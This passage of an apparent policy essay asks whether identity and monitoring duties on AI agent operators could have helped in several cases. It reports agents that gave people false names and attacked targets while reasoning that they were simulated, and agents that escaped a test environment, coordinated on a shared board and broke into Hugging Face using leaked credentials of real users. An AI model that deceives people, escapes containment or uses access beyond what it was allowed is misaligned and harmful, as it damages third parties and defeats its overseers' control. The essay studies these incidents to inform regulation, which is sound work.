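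Telling the agent about the duty might not have been enough either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. An agent that believes this may see no need to answer its targets honestly. AISI cautions that it can't be certain when the agent in the original incident understood that it was acting in the real world.

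A credential attached to each account would have had a better chance of working. Suppose GitHub, which hosted the discussion, let account holders prove that a verified person or company was responsible for the account, without publishing the name. The maintainer could then have given little weight to praise from unverified accounts. GitHub could also have warned if one operator had verified both the submitting account and the endorsing one. The proof should be optional, because many honest volunteers write software under pseudonyms.

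The draft clause wouldn't apply because nobody was buying, booking or paying for anything. If a legislature extended it to software contributions, AISI would be the operator, and its penalty would be capped at $500 because it neither ordered the false names nor ignored a complaint. An elaborate deception could therefore bring no larger a penalty than failing to answer a question while booking a restaurant table.

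Lack of monitoring is a better basis for a larger penalty. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the common failure in this and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The clause could add a mid-level fine for operators that let agents contact outsiders without live monitoring.

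### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had reported the break-in to the police. But according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't know which model the agents used, and it named nobody as responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The models had escaped from a test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to investigate with a colleague from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the roughly 700 agents in the attack belonged to a group of about 1,200 that had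 exchanged messages on a shared board.

Hugging Face had clear grounds for suspicion, but its staff had no one to question because the agents weren't communicating with them. A duty to answer questions is of little use against an intruder that is trying to avoid contact.

Hugging Face had one earlier chance to ask for identification. Wijk and colleagues report that on 10 July, the day before the break-in began, agents tried to open accounts and requested access to private datasets. The site could have demanded a signed company name before considering those requests. But the agents also used leaked login details that belonged to real users, so any name attached to those accounts would have led investigators to an innocent person.

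The agents chose pseudonyms for use among themselves, and the agent that started the main message board named itself after its assigned task. Like "Ava", such a pseudonym would have given Hugging Face no information.

Even OpenAI couldn't have given the right answer at first. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI's technical report describes how these matches connected the two inquiries.

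If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether the agents were its own, the company could have honestly replied that it had no evidence that they were. A duty triggered by the event, like the one on drivers after an accident, wouldn't have produced an answer sooner, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection. Such a duty would matter more with an operator that preferred to keep quiet.

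A duty to search records might have saved time. After a serious intrusion by unknown agents, a regulator could send technical details of the attack to companies that run large numbers of agents and require them to check their records within a day. If Hugging Face had supplied those details on 16 July, OpenAI might have found the match on the 17th. The attack had ended by then, but Hugging Face was still working out what the intruder had taken. OpenAI also concedes that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response, so better monitoring might have prevented the intrusion.

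The draft clause covers none of this, and extending it to do so would be a mistake. A $500 fine for failing to give a name is trivial compared with a break-in. Duties to monitor agents, keep records and search those records belong in laws on computer security and incident reporting.

### Where suspicion and names failed

| Case | Suspicion as the trigger | A name alone | What could have changed the result |
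|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking | Works here, but only because the agent used one voice for several calls | Tells the manager whom to bill, unless it is false | A duty to answer any clear request, with a number the manager can check |
| Perplexity on Amazon | Fails, because the agent's visits look like a customer's | Fails unless the agent gives it on each visit | An automated question to every visitor and a signed answer, though Amazon might then block the agent |
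| Anonymous political writer | Fails, because it gives the official he criticises a reason to demand his name | Exposes him and barely helps readers | No duty to name him; a separate law for coordinated deception |
| AISI's test | Works, because people could point to the harmful code | Fails, because the agent invented names | A credential for each account, and live monitoring by AISI |
| Hugging Face | Fails despite strong evidence, because there was nobody to ask | Fails, because the agents used other people's accounts | Better monitoring, or a duty on operators to search their records; a checkable name would have closed only one route |
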